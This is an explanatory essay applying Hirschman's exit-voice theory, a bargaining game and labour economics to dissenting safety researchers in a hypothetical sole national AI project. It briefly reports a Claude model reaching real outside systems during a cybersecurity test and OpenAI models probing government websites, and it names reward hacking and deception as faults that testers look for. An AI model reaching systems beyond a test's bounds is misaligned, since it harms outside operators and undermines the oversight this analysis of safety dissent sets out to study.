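# Loss of exit options for dissenting safety researchers in a sole AI project

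## What a sole AI project is, and who would dissent in it

Companies that build advanced AI employ researchers to find out whether new models are dangerous. Sometimes one of these researchers comes to think that the company is about to call a model safe too early. The researcher can object inside the company and, if that fails, resign and join another laboratory, found one, or advise somebody who runs one. Managers know this, and it may be part of why they listen. The question is how much of the researcher's influence depends on those other laboratories and would be lost if there were only one.

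A *sole AI project* is the only organisation in a country or bloc that is both able and allowed to build the most advanced AI, whether a state or a company runs it. A project can become the sole one because others lack the chips, money or know-how, or because the law bars them. An American project with a Chinese rival would still count, because few American researchers could take their objections or skills to a laboratory in Beijing. No sole project exists as of December 2026, so any statement about how one would treat its dissenters is an inference from past or existing companies, weapons programmes and public agencies.

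### Three routes to a sole project

The best-known call for a government programme comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. In November 2024, in the annual report that accompanies its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the Commission recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, also used the comparison in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

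Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay from the week the report came out, quotes the Commission's short recommendation in full and finds almost no trace of the idea elsewhere in the report's nearly 800 pages. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment and services a "DX rating", which puts the government first in the queue for them. Hyperdimensional explains that the rating would cover every chip that Nvidia sells and every suitable chip already in American data centres, but would not let the government seize private property. Read literally, the recommendation would make the government a very large customer and leave the other laboratories in business.

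A government could go further by denying those laboratories the computing power they need. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how this might happen under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce supplies. The government would direct the computing power to its own project, and nobody else could then train a frontier model. The effect would resemble nationalisation, although every company would keep its owners. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this, but adds that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

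The nearest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the threatened penalties included use of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of such an order depended on what exactly the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities "cut both ways". No court had to decide, because by Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and had instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government. The episode is weak evidence about whether the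 government could use the Act to close every laboratory but one, because even the threatened order concerned only the terms on which the military could use an existing product.

A sole project would also be hard to staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. A government can requisition a data centre much more easily than a willing research team. If that is right, researchers might have their greatest bargaining power while a state project was still being assembled, and lose much of it once the project had trained replacements. Hyperdimensional raises the question of whether the many non-citizens at American AI companies could work on such a project. Anyone the project turned away would have no say inside it and no comparable laboratory in the country to join.

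Companies might also merge, with or without a push from the state. Hyperdimensional raises this possibility too, along with the question of who would choose among the companies' different technical approaches. Competition law is an obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow development. Four customers then sued them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, for allegedly breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If a joint slowdown can lead to a lawsuit, a merger of the leading laboratories would presumably need the government's consent or a new law. After a merger, a researcher who had left one company for another over safety would find both under the same management.

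The remaining route, which needs no deal or statute, is for one company to pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. High costs might cause this. Hyperdimensional cites forecasts, which it doubts, that future data centres will cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion each. AI that speeds up AI research might also cause it, because the company with the best model would then improve the fastest. The trailing companies would still exist and hire, so a researcher who quit the leader could find safety work with them, but it would be on weaker models, and the researcher could do little to help a more careful competitor reach the frontier first.

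A dissenter's position would differ between these routes. A state programme would probably subject researchers to secrecy law and security vetting, while a merged company might rely on ordinary employment contracts. If one company had a decisive lead, dissenters would still have some exit options, but those options would be worth less. "Sole" is also a matter of degree, since a six-month lead restricts a researcher far less than a ten-year one.

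### Safety staff and the judgement that a model is safe

Some safety staff research *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, or attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. Staff also watch for deception and for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a method its designers did not want. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the persistence of such faults as evidence about whether anyone can control systems more intelligent than people, so a single test result can matter well beyond the model tested.

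A *safety declaration* is an official judgement that a model is safe enough for the next step, which may be further training, use inside the organisation, or release to the public. It is *premature* if it comes before the evidence supports it. AI companies prepare for these judgements by publishing safety frameworks, in which they name worrying capabilities and describe how they will respond if a model shows them, whether by adding safeguards, notifying an internal body or the government, or stopping. The frameworks also specify when staff must test models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework in September 2025 required tests at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The threshold was a fourfold increase for Anthropic and a sixfold increase for Google DeepMind.

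The frameworks left much to judgement. Hastings-Woodhouse found that only xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and even xAI had not set the scores that would trigger a response. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, though it expected to reach that level within two years. When thresholds are this loose, two competent people can disagree about whether a model with a given result has passed. Much of the dissent in a sole project would probably be of this kind, rather than about outright fraud, which is easier to recognise and which the law covers more fully.

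Gibbons observes that at the companies, single individuals such as Amodei or OpenAI's Sam Altman decide whether to release a powerful model. A state project might give that decision to an official or, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, to a board of technical experts. Under her proposal, the project would have to present a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe, before moving to the next stage of development. In each of these arrangements, whoever decides is unlikely to have run the tests, so they depend on what the staff report and how much of it reaches them through the hierarchy.

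That is why staff often see the contrary evidence first. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that serious risks, if they appear, "will first be known to technical teams working directly with models." Some dangers can arise during training or internal use, before any customer or outside tester has touched the model. A model's capabilities can also surprise the people who built it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model reached real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites. The public learned of these events when the companies announced them.

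Knowing about a problem early is of little use if nobody acts on it. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report, also from September 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, schedule pressure led executives to dismiss a problem their staff had seen. A sole project racing a foreign rival would face schedule pressure too.

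Dissenting staff may still be wrong. A tester may have one alarming result while the leadership has ten reassuring ones, and safety researchers disagree among themselves about how much risk is tolerable. The case for protecting dissent is only that someone who can act on contrary evidence, and who has no stake in the schedule, should see it before the model moves to the next stage.

### What a dissenter can do

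The terms *exit* and *voice* come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked when members of a failing organisation leave and when they complain. *Exit* means leaving an organisation because one objects to what it does. *Voice* means trying to change the organisation by objecting, internally or in public. *Whistleblowing* is reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone outside the normal chain of command, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist. A *nondisclosure obligation* is a duty, under a contract or a secrecy law, not to reveal specified information. A *security clearance* is revocable government permission to see classified information.

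In practice, being able to leave and being able to speak up affect each other. A researcher with a good job waiting elsewhere risks less by speaking up, so the option to leave can make dissent less risky even for people who never use it. A nondisclosure obligation limits what researchers can say after they leave. In a classified project, losing a clearance would mean losing access to the evidence as well as the job.

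Two Anthropic researchers responded differently to similar fears in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, publicly resigned. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent but stayed at the company. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, praises Coxon for leaving and condemns researchers like Hubinger for carrying on. Ackerman overlooks that researchers who stay can still see the test results and object to them. Coxon's case also complicates the idea that competition protects dissenters, because a rival laboratory offers little to a researcher who thinks it is just as reckless. His work on pretraining shows that dissent can also come from people without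 "safety" in their job titles.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Several AI companies still compete. When President Donald Trump hosted AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord on the safety of advanced models, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, each of which could give a worried employee somewhere to take an objection. But the accord is voluntary, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

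Washington has more influence over the companies than the word "voluntary" suggests, as the February dispute with Anthropic showed. It was also involved in the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too powerful for immediate public release. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, played a role in how the administration handled it. A researcher who objects to a release may therefore already have two audiences, the employer and the government, which would be the same in a state-run project.

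On 19 September Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military service he created in his first term, which suggested that the government might be planning an AI organisation of its own. According to Curi, the announcement surprised his own advisers, who did not know what form it would take. Then on 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy and consulting companies, consumers, religious groups and others, and mentions no laboratory and no power to decide who may train a model. Trump had also promised in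 September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, which is hard to reconcile with merging the industry into one project.

Arguments about public ownership have continued. Ackerman wants the companies nationalised because a handful of very rich men control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, while most people have "no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell a real warning from a sales pitch. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer rejects both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright ownership, from "soft" forms such as shareholdings and profit-sharing, and argues that either would replace competition and experiment with political choices. He prefers broad taxes and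 general regulation. Administration officials have reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes, a soft form of nationalisation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked the idea as hypocritical, coming from people who had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

For a dissenting researcher, the number of employers left after nationalisation matters more than whether it was hard or soft. If the government owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, someone who quit one could still apply to the other. But both companies would answer in part to the government, which would lose money whenever a public warning drove down the share price of either.

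## Hirschman's theory applied to a project without rivals

Hirschman set out his account of exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of its starting points was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly for years even though trucks competed with it for cargo. Hirschman argued that the shippers with the most reason to complain had switched to trucks, and that the railway's managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the state covered it. In his account, competition removed the critics without putting the pressure on managers to improve that economists would expect.

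Hirschman argued that people who can leave easily are less willing to go to the trouble of complaining, but that their complaints are more effective when managers know they could leave. He concluded that complaining, which he called voice, works best where exit is possible but not too easy, or too attractive at the first sign of trouble. A sole AI project would take away most of its researchers' exits. They might object more often, because leaving would no longer be the easier course, but achieve less each time, because managers would have little fear of losing them. The theory does not settle which effect would be larger.

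### Would people who cannot leave object more?

There is some evidence that people protest more when it is harder for them to leave. In a 1974 essay that shares the main title of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) describes a survey of residents of Columbus, Ohio, about problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to respond with political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, and Hirschman's explanation was that segregation made it harder for them to move. He also cites a study of rural Italy before the First World War, in which provinces with little emigration had more labour militancy and more socialist voters. The study attributed the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, so emigration may not have caused it. Neither finding shows whether protest worked. Dowding and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice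 and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of research on Hirschman's scheme and found the results "somewhat disappointing", partly because researchers had not distinguished between different kinds of exit and of voice.

Hirschman's best-known example is a public school that gets worse. The parents who care most about education, and who would have fought hardest to improve the school, move their children to private schools. If the public school had a tight monopoly, they would have to stay and fight. Hirschman thought that having no exit was better than having a limited one only under two conditions. Departures must drain away the most alert members without making managers improve, and those members must be able to make themselves heard if they cannot leave.

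Departures from AI companies may well not make managers improve. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that top researchers were still moving between the leading laboratories. In his 1974 essay, Hirschman pointed out that when dissatisfied customers switch between equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none notices the discontent. Similarly, two laboratories that lose equally worried researchers to each other might have little reason to change how they test models. To the extent that this describes the AI industry, a sole project would remove less pressure on managers than it seems to.

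It is less certain that researchers with no way out could make themselves heard. Hirschman's own life supplied an extreme case. Heins (2020) quotes him on the young Jews who, like him, left Germany after Hitler took power, and who "left a severely weakened [Jewish] community behind." Hirschman thought repressed guilt about this might be the true origin of the book, but he also wrote that nobody could have used voice effectively there, whether they left or stayed. No workplace dispute resembles that situation, but keeping critics inside does no good anywhere unless someone has to listen to them.

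Hirschman's favourite evidence on the other side came from American political parties. Voters far from the centre have no other party to go to, so a standard theory of elections predicted that parties would ignore them and court the middle. Instead, the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats nominated George McGovern in 1972. He took this as a sign that people with nowhere to go use voice with special energy and can gain power by it. But party activists help choose the candidate, whereas a safety researcher in a sole project would usually have no vote on a safety declaration.

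A sole project might also leave dissenters a few lesser places to go. Hirschman used the term *lazy monopoly* for an organisation that is comfortable with a little competition because it takes away the most troublesome customers. He saw the same thing in Latin American politics, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A Colombian law paid former presidents far more if they lived abroad. A sole AI project racing a foreign rival would be under pressure to move fast, but it could still be lazy about safety. If objectors could take a university post or join a much weaker laboratory, its managers might be glad to see them go, knowing that no serious competitor would gain from it.

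The managers might also respond to critics who cannot leave by silencing them. In the 1974 essay, Hirschman discussed the political scientist Stein Rokkan's finding that states in the centre of Europe had crushed voice when they stopped people and territories from leaving. Hirschman then proposed, not too seriously, that a state can control only two of three things: how many people leave, how much they protest, and how much repression it uses. Fidel Castro wanted little protest and only limited repression in Cuba, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of people emigrate. By this reasoning, a sole project whose staff could not go elsewhere would have to tolerate more objections or punish more of the people who made them. Hirschman warned against making too much of this proposal, since the freedom to leave does not always quieten those who stay.

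### Loyalty and the reasons people stay

In the book, loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. Hirschman drew a diagram of its effects, with a member's disagreement with the organisation on one axis and the amount of effective voice on the other. At first the member complains mildly. As disagreement grows, it reaches a point at which someone without loyalty would leave. The loyal member stays, becomes increasingly unhappy and presses harder, so the line steepens. (Hirschman recalled that German Communists who disliked the party line spoke of having stomach aches.) Later the member threatens to leave, and the line jumps because the threat makes the complaint more effective. Finally loyalty gives out and the member leaves. The further this point is from the one at which someone without loyalty would have left, the stronger the loyalty.

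Even members with no loyalty to a sole project would have few reasons to leave, so they would do so much later, if at all. The jump in pressure that comes when members threaten to leave might also disappear. Hirschman observed that an organisation able to punish people for leaving also deters them from threatening to, since it could punish anyone who makes the threat. Unhappy members would still press harder and harder, but they might do so for years without being able to add the threat that would make managers take notice.

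Apart from loyalty, dissenters have a reason to stay when leaving would not free them from the harm they object to. A customer can get rid of a bad car by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a disastrous foreign policy still lives in the country that pursues it. Hirschman called such things public evils and argued that nobody can fully exit from them. People who leave still care about what the organisation does, so they are choosing between fighting it from inside and fighting it from outside. A researcher who thinks a model could endanger everyone faces this choice however many laboratories there are, because changing jobs does not make anyone safer. A rival laboratory does, however, offer computing power, colleagues and the chance to show that a more careful method works. Critics who left a sole project would have to oppose it from a much weaker position.

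Public evils can also keep people from leaving, because members of an organisation that is doing great harm and seems likely to do worse may feel they have to stay to prevent the worst. The feeling grows stronger as things deteriorate. Hirschman suspected this was often an excuse for opportunism. He applied the idea to officials under President Lyndon Johnson who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. He relied on James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House. Thomson described how the administration tamed its doubters by giving each a recognised role as the in-house sceptic. Speaking up eased the sceptic's conscience and let his colleagues feel they had heard the other side. Since everyone knew in advance what he would say, they could also discount it. In Hirschman's reading, the doubters gave up the threat to resign in exchange for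 this role.

Many of these officials could have found respectable work in universities, law firms or foundations, but they stayed, so their superiors had little to fear. Likewise, rival laboratories protect dissent only if managers believe that some of the staff would leave. The arrival of a sole project might change little for a researcher who would never resign anyway.

### A game between a researcher and her managers

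Hirschman never put his argument into mathematics. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) does so with a game between a citizen and a government. The game can also describe a safety researcher and the managers of an AI project. Before it begins, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. In the AI project, suppose the managers have cancelled tests that the researcher thinks are necessary before a safety declaration.

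The researcher can leave, stay and keep quiet, or object. If she objects, the managers either restore the tests or ignore her. If they ignore her, she can still leave or stay. Objecting reduces her utility by *c*, however the managers respond. Leaving is worth *E* to her, and staying quietly is worth 0. Her staying is worth *L* to the managers. Clark and colleagues call staying quietly "loyalty", but their loyal citizens stay because they are powerless to do anything else, not out of the attachment Hirschman meant.

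The table gives the payoffs, first in general and then for three illustrative sets of values. The cost of objecting is 0.2 throughout. Each pair lists the researcher's payoff first, then the managers'.

| How the game ends | In general | E = 0.5, L = 1.5 | E = −0.5, L = 1.5 | E = 0.5, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E; 1 | 0.5; 1 | −0.5; 1 | 0.5; 1 |
| She stays and keeps quiet | 0; 1 + L | 0; 2.5 | 0; 2.5 | 0; 1.5 |
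| She objects and the managers give way | 1 − c; L | 0.8; 1.5 | 0.8; 1.5 | 0.8; 0.5 |
| She objects, they ignore her, she leaves | E − c; 1 | 0.3; 1 | −0.7; 1 | 0.3; 1 |
| She objects, they ignore her, she stays | −c; 1 + L | −0.2; 2.5 | −0.2; 2.5 | −0.2; 1.5 |

One solves the game by working backwards from the last choice. Suppose a researcher has a decent job waiting elsewhere (*E* = 0.5) and the managers badly want to keep her (*L* = 1.5). If they ignored her objection, she would leave, because 0.3 is better than −0.2. The managers would then get 1, but they get 1.5 by giving way, so they give way. She can foresee this, so she objects and gets her tests, for a payoff of 0.8 rather than 0.5 for leaving at once or 0 for keeping quiet.

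Now suppose that the other laboratories disappear and leaving is worth −0.5 to her. If the managers ignored her objection, she would stay, because −0.2 is better than −0.7. They would have both the researcher and their early declaration, an outcome worth 2.5 to them. Objecting would only leave her 0.2 worse off, so she says nothing. Her value to the project and the importance of the cancelled tests have not changed.

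In the last column, she has a good job to go to, but the managers can do without her (*L* = 0.5). They would rather lose her and keep the early declaration, for a payoff of 1, than give way, for a payoff of 0.5. Since an objection would fail and lower her payoff by 0.2, she leaves at once without objecting and gets 0.5. A manager looking at the personnel records would see an ordinary resignation.

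In general, the managers give way only if *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1. Clark and colleagues conclude that Hirschman was wrong to think that people try voice first and turn to exit only if voice looks hopeless. In their game, the prospect of exit makes voice effective. They point to East Germany, whose citizens were mostly quiet until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Once East Germans had a way out, crowds began to demonstrate in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the regime eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Hirschman came to a similar view of these events. His essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993, online 2011) describes how mass flight and mass protest together brought down the regime, although people had earlier experienced the two mainly as alternatives. One revolution is weak evidence, though, and this one had other causes, including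 Moscow's unwillingness to send in troops.

Hirschman's worry about exits that are too easy also applies in the game. If *E* is greater than 1 − *c* (here, 0.8), the researcher leaves even though the managers would have given way. Suppose competition for talent has made leaving worth 0.9 to a well-known AI researcher. If some rival laboratories then closed and the figure fell to 0.5, she would object instead of resigning, and the managers would give way. She would stay silent only if the figure fell below 0. Losing a few competitors could therefore improve matters, even if losing all of them would be disastrous.

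It is uncertain whether a sole project would push *E* below 0. Clark and colleagues define exit broadly, as any withdrawal of loyalty, including doing less work. Researchers in a sole project could still change fields or do the minimum, and some might prefer one of these to staying on as before. *E* would also depend on the pay they lost. The project could have this effect even if it trapped only the people best placed to see the danger.

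Having only one project would, however, make bluffing harder. Managers often do not know whether an employee has another offer. Clark and colleagues show that people with no real exit can benefit from this uncertainty, because managers may give way rather than call a bluff. With the payoffs above, managers should give way if they think there is at least a 1/*L* chance that the objector would leave, which is two-thirds when *L* is 1.5. A researcher without an offer can credibly threaten to leave when several laboratories are hiring, but not when everybody knows that there is only one project and that she has few alternatives.

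### Automation and the value of a researcher

The researcher who has a good job to go to but still leaves in silence does so because her managers no longer need her much. Automation could put many researchers in the same position. As AI systems take over more of the research, each person becomes less valuable to keep, and once *L* drops below 1, no outside offer will make the managers listen. This could happen in a competitive industry as easily as in a sole project, because rival laboratories offer little protection if all of them can replace their staff.

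Clark and colleagues use their game to explain a similar problem in countries with oil. A government that lives on taxes has to please people who could take their money elsewhere, while one that lives on oil revenue does not. They argue that the effect depends on the share of a government's income that comes from resources, rather than the absolute amount. By analogy, the measure to watch in an AI project would be the share of its work that still needs people who might leave, not just how capable its models are. A project could have very powerful AI and still depend on a dozen people who understand its tests.

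They also argue that oil has done little damage to democracy in countries such as Norway and Canada, because democratic institutions were well established there before the oil money arrived. If the analogy holds, safety researchers have a reason to seek binding protections while managers still need their work. If managers expect to automate that work, their promise to keep listening would mean little, because automation would remove their reason to keep the promise. The comparison is imperfect because governments don't use oil to check whether their other projects are safe. A project that automated its safety research would use it for such checks, and would have to decide whether to trust the results.

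*L* also depends on what the managers gain from moving early, because Clark and colleagues set that gain at 1 and measure the managers' other payoffs relative to it. If a race with a foreign rival doubled the value of an early declaration, a researcher previously worth 1.5 to the managers would be worth only 0.75 on the new scale, and they would let her go. A foreign laboratory that she could never join might therefore still weaken her bargaining position in her own project.

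Safety researchers may have an advantage over other staff because *L* can include political support or legitimacy as well as useful work. A project might want to keep its best-known safety experts because their presence reassures Congress or the public. That would give them influence even if AI systems did most of their research, but it would also give managers a reason to keep them on as tame sceptics of the kind Thomson described.

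### What the game leaves out

The game has only two players, and the managers' payoff is the same whether an ignored researcher leaves quietly or publicly explains why. Jacob Coxon gave his reasons publicly when he left Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said, and a day later it put the audience for his posts at more than 100 million people. The political scientist Brian Barry criticised Hirschman in 1974 for treating exit and voice as a single choice, when a person decides separately whether to leave and whether to speak. Coxon did both, while the two employees spoke without leaving.

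Suppose the game is changed so that the researcher whom the managers can do without (*L* = 0.5) will resign and describe the danger in public if they ignore her, which would lower their payoff by 0.6. Ignoring her now leaves them with 0.4 instead of 1, while giving way still brings 0.5, so they restore the tests. Publicity can therefore give influence to people whose labour nobody needs, which would become more important as research is automated. A sole project bound by secrecy law would be able to take away much of this influence, and a project with no customers or recruits to lose might care less about a scandal.

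Clark and colleagues also assume that objecting always has a cost. Hirschman made the same assumption in 1970 but changed his mind after the American protests against the invasion of Cambodia, when he saw that people can find taking part in a cause rewarding in itself. He expected this to happen most where the public interest is at stake. A customer who dislikes a car's design will buy another make, he wrote, while "safety problems will bring out voice." A researcher with a strong conscience might likewise prefer objecting in vain to keeping quiet. In the game, she would speak even with *E* at −0.5. The managers would still ignore her, because her conscience doesn't make her more likely to leave, but her warning would at least be on record for others to read.

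Concern for outsiders can strengthen a researcher's motive to object but also weaken her threat to leave. The cancelled tests protect people outside the game, and a researcher who cares about those people will want the tests back far more than her own interests would suggest. But she may also feel that leaving would mean abandoning them, and if her managers know this, they can safely ignore her. A rival laboratory that took safety more seriously would change that, because she could leave and still help protect those people.

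The most basic objection is that voice can inform people as well as threaten them. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Clark and colleagues from another political scientist, argues that they reach their result by treating politics as a zero-sum contest in which everyone has full information. Rulers often do not know how their policies affect people, and they share some interests with those they rule. The managers of an AI project presumably do not want a catastrophe either, so a clear test result might persuade them without anyone threatening to resign. Hirschman had made a related point about services that nobody yet knows how to provide well, such as day care in the early 1970s. A producer who is still learning gets much more from a detailed complaint than from a customer who leaves silently. AI safety fits this description well. But safety evidence is often ambiguous, and a manager under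 pressure can interpret it in the convenient way, so bargaining power probably matters more in those disputes.

*Taking Voice Seriously* also argues that having no way to leave can help people organise. When everybody is stuck with the same problem, each person has more reason to join in, and people who stay in one place for years build the ties that collective action needs. On this view, governments would respond well when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible, and less well in between, when dissatisfied people neither leave nor organise. If AI projects worked the same way, the worst arrangement for dissent might be one dominant company with a few weak competitors, rather than a true monopoly.

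A safety team could object as a group, and it would be much harder to replace than one researcher. But secrecy could easily prevent this, because people can organise only if they know that others share their worry, and a project that compartmentalises its staff may keep them from finding out. The author concedes that under Clark and colleagues' assumptions, even an organised group would need a way to threaten to withdraw its support. The author presents the argument as a hypothesis that still needs experiments and observational studies, and nobody has tested it on AI researchers.

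### Silence as evidence of safety

A minister or board member who hears that the staff of a sole project have raised no objections to a new model cannot conclude that they are content. Clark and colleagues point out that people may also be silent because they expect an objection to fail. In an extended version of their game, the government first decides whether to take anything from its citizens, and it takes nothing if it depends on people who could leave, because it knows what would follow. Similarly, managers at an AI company who needed their safety staff might never cancel the tests, so the staff would have nothing to object to. Powerful and powerless researchers can therefore both be silent, and an outsider could not tell which they were. Observers misread silence in a similar way in East Germany, where the regime looked stable until its citizens gained a way to leave.

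A calculation makes the difference easier to see. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Say that there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, before anyone has heard from the staff. In a laboratory where people feel free to object, the chance that nobody does is 0.3 if the model is dangerous and 0.95 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of danger after silence:

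(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

Silence has brought the chance of danger down from 20 percent to about 7 percent. An overseer would be right to find it reassuring.

In a sole project where people have little to gain from objecting, silence might have a probability of 0.9 if the model is dangerous and 0.98 if it is not:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.19

The chance of danger is now about 19 percent, close to the original 20 percent, so the overseer has learned almost nothing from the same answer. Out of a thousand such models, 200 would be dangerous, and the staff would keep quiet about 180 of them, compared with 60 in the open laboratory. If nobody ever objected, as in the game when exit has negative value, silence would leave the estimate at exactly 20 percent.

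With these numbers, an objection in the quiet project would still raise the chance that a model is dangerous to about 56 percent, compared with 78 percent in the open one. But the quiet project's managers would hear only 36 objections for every thousand models, instead of 180, and they might take the small number as a sign that all was well.

In a sole project with a large staff, the silence of ten researchers might be hardly better evidence of safety than the silence of one. If each researcher decided independently whether to speak up, with a 0.9 probability of staying quiet when there was a danger and 0.98 when there was none, the silence of all ten would lower the chance of danger to about 10 percent. But they would all have the same employer and the same lack of alternatives, so whatever kept one of them quiet would probably keep the others quiet too.

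## What a single employer does to the price of dissent

The risk a researcher takes by objecting depends largely on where she could work next. Economists have studied a simpler version, in which the employer sets only the pay. A labour market with one employer, or so few that they can set the terms, is a *monopsony*, a word the British economist Joan Robinson introduced in 1933.

### Pay and the number of employers

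An employer's power over pay depends on how many people would leave if it paid less. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of labour supply* to the firm, written *e*, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work there when pay changes by 1 percent. If *e* is 5, a firm that cuts pay by 1 percent eventually loses about 5 percent of its staff.

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $1 million a year each, and *e* is 2. To attract one more researcher, it has to raise pay by half a percent, or $5,000. If everyone gets the same salary, the raise for the existing 100 costs another $500,000, so the new researcher really costs about $1.5 million. The laboratory will hire her only if she adds at least that much value. The value that one more worker adds is her *marginal revenue product*, or MRP. A profit-seeking employer goes on hiring until the full cost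 of the next worker equals her MRP, and the wage *w* is then:

w = MRP × e / (1 + e)

When *e* is 2, each researcher receives two-thirds of the value that the last one hired adds. As *e* rises towards infinity, the textbook case of perfect competition, each researcher's pay approaches that full value.

When rival laboratories close, *e* falls. In a simple model with employers of equal size, *e* is the elasticity for the whole field multiplied by the number of employers. If the field's elasticity is 1 and MRP is $1.5 million, five laboratories would pay $1.25 million each, two would pay $1 million each, and one would pay $750,000. Even with one laboratory, *e* would not be zero, because some researchers would take other work rather than accept lower pay.

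The formula assumes that the employer wants profit and pays everyone alike, and a state project might do neither. If it bargained with each person separately, the only one who understood a crucial test might get much more than the formula implies, because neither she nor the project could replace the other.

Staff also care about things other than pay. A laboratory that cancels tests or punishes objectors becomes a worse place to work, much as if it had cut salaries. It loses people over this when *e* is high, but can keep most of them when *e* is low.

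AI researchers currently move easily between employers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If those three companies had been part of the same project as DeepMind, 60 percent of the leavers would have had to go somewhere else. However, the current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed talked about cash offers, low morale and shares in companies that had yet to go public, so the figures are little help in estimating how many researchers would leave over safety.

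### The cost of losing the job

The game between a researcher and her managers left out the managers' option to dismiss her. Dismissal threatens her to the extent that her present job is better than her outside option, the best position she could take after leaving. In a perfectly competitive market the two would be equal, because another employer would hire her at the same pay the next day. A high salary alone therefore does not make her vulnerable.

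Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and thinks there is a 30 percent chance she will be fired if she objects. If rival laboratories are hiring, she expects to find an equivalent job within three months. Being fired would cost her $250,000, so her expected loss from objecting is $75,000. With only one project, she might have to take a job outside frontier AI at $250,000 a year. She would then lose $750,000 a year, and her expected loss over five years would be $1.125 million, fifteen times as much.

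These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what the outside job pays. The table also includes the case where the sole project uses its market power to cut her salary.

| Situation | Loss if she is dismissed | Expected loss at a 30 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are hiring; three months without pay | $250,000 | $75,000 |
| Sole project pays $1 million; outside job pays $250,000 for five years | $3.75 million | $1.125 million |
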